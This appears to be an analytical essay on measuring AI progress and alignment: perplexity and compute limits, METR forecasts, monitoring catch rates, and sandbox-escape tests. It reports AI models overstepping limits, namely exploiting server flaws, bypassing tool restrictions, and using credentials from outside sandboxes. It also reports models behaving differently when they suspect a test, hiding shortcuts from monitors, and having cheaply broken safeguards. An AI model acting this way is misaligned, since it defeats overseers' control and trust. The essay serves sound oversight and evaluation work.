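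A newer proposal would measure how companies divide their compute instead of how much goes into one model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for companies to disclose the shares they spend on serving customers, safety and research into stronger models, and for an independent auditor to check the figures. In the paper's example, the share for research into stronger models falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The cap would also slow the search for more efficient methods, which a threshold on single models doesn't limit. But auditors would need to see how a company uses nearly all of its computers.

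### Limits measured in perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The test uses only the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The corresponding losses are about 1.39 and 0.69.

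Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Perplexity can't go below 1, so these must be losses. If they use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and below about 2.2 for the latest models.

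In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He wants developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman had already linked it to the White House Accords, in which laboratories agreed to develop safety standards. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

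Perplexity has an advantage over benchmarks because it has no short list of questions for models to master. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike training compute, it also reflects more efficient pretraining, because a better method lowers perplexity even if the amount of compute stays the same.

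### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures behind this objection, with scores from a capability index that Anthropic calls AECI:

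| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among developers never to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked the release of GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

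Kaplan also worries that a company that can't improve its pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. And a company can shift its measured perplexity by changing how it trains or tests a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

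Comparing different companies' models by loss is awkward because the models divide text into tokens differently. Long tokens are harder to guess than short ones, so two equally good models can have different losses. Each company has also measured its own models with its own code, so the slopes of the curves can be compared but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix much of this fairly easily with a shared set of texts.

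Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's ECI from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. At those rates, a 20-point gain would take about 2.9 years under a limit instead of 1.5.

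The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The result also comes from a period without any limit. If companies moved their best researchers to reinforcement learning, progress at a fixed perplexity might speed up, or slow down as the easy gains ran out.

The two companies disagree less than their articles might suggest. Pachocki asked for other measurements besides perplexity and, according to Larsen and colleagues, acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining. So the GPT-4o and o3 figures rule out perplexity as the only limit, which he didn't propose. The remaining dispute is whether an incomplete limit would do good or harm. It would do harm if it pushed companies towards riskier methods without slowing them much. Larsen and colleagues think it would do good on balance, because extending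 a weak common standard is easier than starting without one. But they would also limit research into better pretraining, because otherwise companies could save up improvements and use them all at once when the limit ended.

### Time horizons and dated forecasts

Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, where Larsen works, use METR's time horizons to predict when AI will gain particular abilities. The predicted dates are very sensitive to a few choices. If the best model can complete one-hour tasks half the time, the horizon has to double about 7.4 times to reach a month's work, or about 167 hours. That takes 4.3 years if the horizon doubles every seven months, as in METR's first paper, and 2.5 years if it doubles every four months, which is closer to more recent estimates.

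The date also depends on the required success rate. METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which adds 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 14 to 18 months at the slower pace. One government could plan for AI to do a month's work within three years and another could plan for nearly six, and both could be using METR's figures correctly.

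## What a set of indicators useful for alignment would add

Policy arguments have relied on Arena points, training compute and time horizons, but none of these measures alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. An alignment indicator would need a clear definition of the quality it measures, a unit and a denominator. Its publisher would also have to state the test conditions, name a threshold that would change somebody's decision, let someone other than the developer measure it, and plan for developers gaming it.

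It is easy to choose the wrong denominator for an incident rate. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company later found a fourth, then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Counting only the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access gives one in 2.3 million. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an opportunity to reach a real system.

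Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. A company that reports only internally has fewer chances to find such gaps.

Thresholds need a rule for uncertain cases. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the company would need a rule set in advance, such as acting once the top of the plausible range passes two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)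 agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Existing sets of indicators

In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who had helped write the first AI Index, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. They thought rule-making would otherwise be too slow to keep up. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States now do part of this work. But the proposal is mainly a plan for an institution and leaves open which indicators would matter most for alignment.

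The OECD developed its AI Capability Indicators over five years with more than 50 experts and released a beta version in June 2025. The indicators rate AI on five levels for each of nine human abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and robotic intelligence. Each level describes what systems can do accurately and consistently, which is stricter than requiring a single high score. The OECD also drafted an indicator of consciousness but left it out of the beta version.

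OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the ratings current and linking them to jobs as the priorities for 2026. The first full version depends on feedback and on a procedure for regular updates. The work on jobs has already produced a measure of how closely AI matches each occupation, with office and administrative work the closest match, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. This is useful to an education ministry, but the nine scales cover abilities, so a model that became better at reading people would score higher on social interaction whether it used the skill to help or deceive them.

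A dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, comes closer to the subject. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced it in late 2025, with a Risk Index that averages six tests covering answers to dual-use virology questions, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and harmful conduct in two sets of text games. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at launch, 33.6, while Gemini 3 Pro led both capability rankings and came ninth on risk. The center runs the models itself, so the comparison is fair, which developers' own figures often aren't. Still, misconduct in a text game is very different from misconduct by an agent with a company's passwords, and none of the six tests examines monitoring or the use of AI inside laboratories.

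The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures some of what dashboards omit, because it grades companies instead of models. For the July edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, including tests of how much a model helps people do harm, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of models used internally. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so readers can compare a company's results over time, although one reviewer was new.

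The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Only five of the nine answered the institute's survey, and the institute can't independently verify their claims. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before most of the summer's incidents became public. The index is therefore better at showing whether a company has a procedure for monitoring its models than whether the monitoring would catch anything.

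### Seven candidates

A set built for alignment could start with these.

| Indicator | Measure | Present data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful propensities | Share of realistic runs in which a model breaks a clear limit | Developers' tests; AISI's replays of incidents | Testers choose the temptations |
| Evaluation awareness | Difference in conduct between runs with and without suspicion of a test | Developers' and AISI's tests | Often requires access to the model's internal workings |
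| Strength of safeguards | Cost of getting round them | Outside attack tests | One published attack can make the figure obsolete |
| Monitoring | Share of models' work monitored, and share of planted problems caught | METR's experiments; scattered company figures | Real problems may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| Automation of AI research | Speed-up in research, and the part due to AI | Company reports; METR's assessment of Anthropic | Most of the best evidence is confidential |
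| Delay before outside testing | Days from first internal use to first outside test | Occasional outside assessments | Companies decide what counts as first use |
| Safety research relative to capability | Yearly progress on safety problems, next to progress in capability | Lists of publications | Papers are easy to count and hard to weigh |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that many existing propensity tests ask a model what it would do, with nothing at stake, and combine the answers into one score that depends on the mix of situations. Better situations could come from real cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. In other cases,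 Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Testers could build scenarios that offer similar opportunities and measure how often a model declines them.

The threshold for evaluation awareness should apply to "evaluation invariance", cheema's term for how consistently a model behaves whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

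The cost of breaking a model's safeguards is a convenient measure of their strength. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, testers attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. They broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They failed to break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a richer or more skilled attacker might have succeeded, so the result for these two models is only a lower limit on the cost. The cost can also fall suddenly. If one team spends $50,000 finding an attack and posts it online, the next attacker pays almost nothing until the developer fixes the weakness.

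### Planted problems and missed ones

Indicators for monitoring should include both the share of AI activity that is monitored and the share of problems the monitor catches, because a company could monitor everything with a system that notices very little. Testers measure the catch rate by planting problems and counting how many the monitor catches. METR (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on one of its standard tasks while pursuing a hidden side task, and another model reviewed their actions. Detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. A catch rate therefore goes out of date when a company deploys a stronger agent and keeps the old monitor.

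With both numbers, a reader can estimate how many problems went unnoticed:

estimated total = confirmed cases ÷ (share of work monitored × share of planted problems caught)

If a company monitors 80% of its agents' work and its monitor catches 60% of planted problems, then 12 confirmed real problems imply an estimated total of 25 (12 / (0.8 × 0.6)). This assumes that the unmonitored work resembles the monitored work and that real problems are as easy to spot as planted ones. If a model hid evidence of what it did, real problems would be harder to spot and the true total would be higher.

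Anthropic has published a figure of this kind for Claude Mythos 5.1, reporting that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). The actions were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. At a rate of 0.01%, a billion completions would include 100,000 with such actions, and the real number would be higher if the monitor missed some.

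### Clocks and publication counts

Staff can use a model for months before anyone outside the company tests it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If each company also logged the date it first used a model internally, it could report how many days passed before outside testing began. A company might shorten that figure by calling the first months of use an experiment, so the count would have to start from an event that is hard to relabel, such as the first time the model edits the company's own code. The time it takes to discover an incident is also worth measuring. The fourth break-in that Anthropic disclosed happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August.

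Comparing safety research with capability is the weakest of the seven ideas. The Future of Life Institute tracks whether companies publish relevant research, but a company can double its papers without making any model safer. Dividing the number of papers by an ECI score also wouldn't make sense, because the ECI scale, like Arena's, has an arbitrary zero. Comparing yearly changes would be more meaningful. If the best ECI score rose by 14 points in a year while monitors caught no more planted problems, safety work would be falling behind in at least one respect.

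### How fast AI research is speeding up

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most developed attempt to measure research automation from outside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

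METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The total speed-up is close to a factor of two, but AI's contribution is clearly smaller, so a threshold of two means little until the company specifies whether it applies to the total or to AI's contribution.

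The amount of code that staff produce is easier to count but harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's code output to infer how much faster its researchers had become, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. A reply to the post works through a simple case. Suppose half of researchers' time goes on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs its usual amount of that other work. Then:

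increase in output = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ coding speed-up)

Coding eight times as fast raises output only about 1.8 times, and even instant coding would at most double it. If a company's code output rises well beyond that, either the other work has become faster too or much of the extra code is worth less. Another commenter's experience fits the second explanation, since AI lets their team test more product ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

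### Leaving the sandbox

An AI agent often works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same test, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

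The fall is far too large to be chance. Even with only 100 scenarios per model, the 95% intervals would be about 30% to 49% for Mythos 5 and 1% to 8% for Mythos 5.2. As long as both models faced the same scenarios, the newer one behaved differently in them. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3%, is too small to interpret, because testers would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to detect it reliably.

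But 3.1% is probably the share of runs in which the model misused what it found outside, not the share in which it got out. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but that misaligned behaviour afterwards has become much rarer. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the improvement as fewer escapes, so a reader could easily confuse the two figures. If Mythos 5.2 reached outside as often as other recent Claude models, it misused what it found in about 9% to 16% of the runs in which it did so.

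Every scenario contains a hole in the sandbox and a reason to use it, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary work either. If one real task in 1,000 ran in a sandbox like that, the test rates would imply 31 cases per million tasks for Mythos 5.2 and 390 for Mythos 5. The relative improvement is the same as in the tests, but the number of incidents depends on how many real tasks run in such sandboxes.

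Test conditions can change the result as much as the choice of model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules, made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. A model that did so in 30% of runs without those measures might do so in about 1% with them. Both figures would be correct, and a customer should look for the one that matches their own setup.

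Suspicion of a test could also explain part of the fall. Mythos 5.2 voices such suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and a low overall rate can hide a high one among the runs where the model suspects nothing:

highest possible rate without suspicion = measured rate ÷ share of runs without suspicion

If the model were suspicious in 90% of runs, a measured rate of 3.1% could mean a rate of up to 31% in the other 10%, not far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If it were suspicious in half the runs, the rate in the other half could be at most about 6%, and most of the improvement would have to be real. The rate should therefore be reported with the share of suspicious runs in the same test.

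### The rule of three

Suppose a later model never misused anything outside the sandbox in 3,000 scenarios. The true rate could still be above zero. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 failures in a million similar situations. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

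Independence is a hard condition to meet. If testers produce the 3,000 scenarios by varying 30 basic situations, and the model behaves the same way in every variation of a situation, they have effectively run only 30 trials. The limit is then nearly 10%. Testers can lower it more by inventing new situations than by adding variations.

The rule also helps set a threshold. A company might decide that no model may work unattended until testers are 95% confident that its rate of misuse is below 1%. About 300 independent scenarios without a failure would be enough. Mythos 5.2, at 3.1%, would not meet this threshold.

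### When an indicator becomes a target

Anthropic runs Siren on new models before release to decide what to fix. That is a good use of the test, but later improvements may be partly specific to the kind of scenario Siren uses. This risk is greater if developers train directly on the measure. In the Google training run that Dragan and Popa described, a misapplied penalty led the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

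To check for overfitting, an outside group could write its own sandbox scenarios, keep them private and publish only the rate of misbehavior. If a model misbehaved in 3% of the developer's scenarios and 15% of the private ones, overfitting to the developer's set would be a likely cause, though the private set might be harder. Running an older model on both sets would help separate the two explanations.

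Short tests make it practical to change the questions often. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, three 25-question tests recovered the three main safety factors using under 2% of the original questions. For several individual benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model were enough. Evaluators could therefore keep a large private pool of questions and draw a different set each time.

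Customers may also be using a different model from the one evaluators tested. The same study compares a service's answers to chosen questions with earlier answers from the model it is supposed to run. This can reveal a substitution, but not whether the right model behaves differently with real customers. To find that out, evaluators need logs of actual use that they can compare with test results.

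### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Most of the seven indicators need data that only developers have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so outsiders should examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise and hold no equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

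OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

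The criticism that METR lacked authority is correct, and its team was small. Bot Mutiny puts the research assessment at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Still, the results suggest that access without authority is worth having. METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do.

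METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that most of the strongest evidence is missing, even if they can't judge it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have reached a different conclusion from it.

More evaluators would help with this. METR appears in both companies' agreements, and Costa had already traced most of the measurements in one public record to a METR programme. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded team could run the same test under identical conditions at two companies and publish both rates. This would reveal fewer secrets than a narrative report and be easier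 for another team to check.

### Separate thresholds instead of one safety score

Averaging the seven indicators, as a publisher will be tempted to do, would hide changes in individual risks. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index already has this problem. If a model's risk score on virology questions rose from 20 to 50 while its score for overconfidence fell from 60 to 30, the average of the six tests would stay the same, and a government worried about biological weapons would see no change. The Future of Life Institute's grades have a similar problem, since Anthropic's overall C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks.

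Even a single rate of unsafe answers can hide differences between models. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports that models with nearly identical overall rates may fail in substantially different categories. It also finds that a strong instruction setting a role, a format and a tone makes models more likely to go along with a harmful request, so dashboards should report the test conditions alongside this score too.

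An average is particularly misleading for safeguards, because attackers can choose which model to attack. If one model costs $300 to break and three equally capable ones cost $100,000 each, the average is about $75,000, but an attacker pays $300. The important figure is the lowest cost of breaking any model capable of serious harm. For monitoring, the equivalent might be the lowest catch rate among the kinds of planted problem that could do the most damage. Each indicator would keep its own threshold, and a publisher who needed a headline could name the thresholds that a model or company had crossed.
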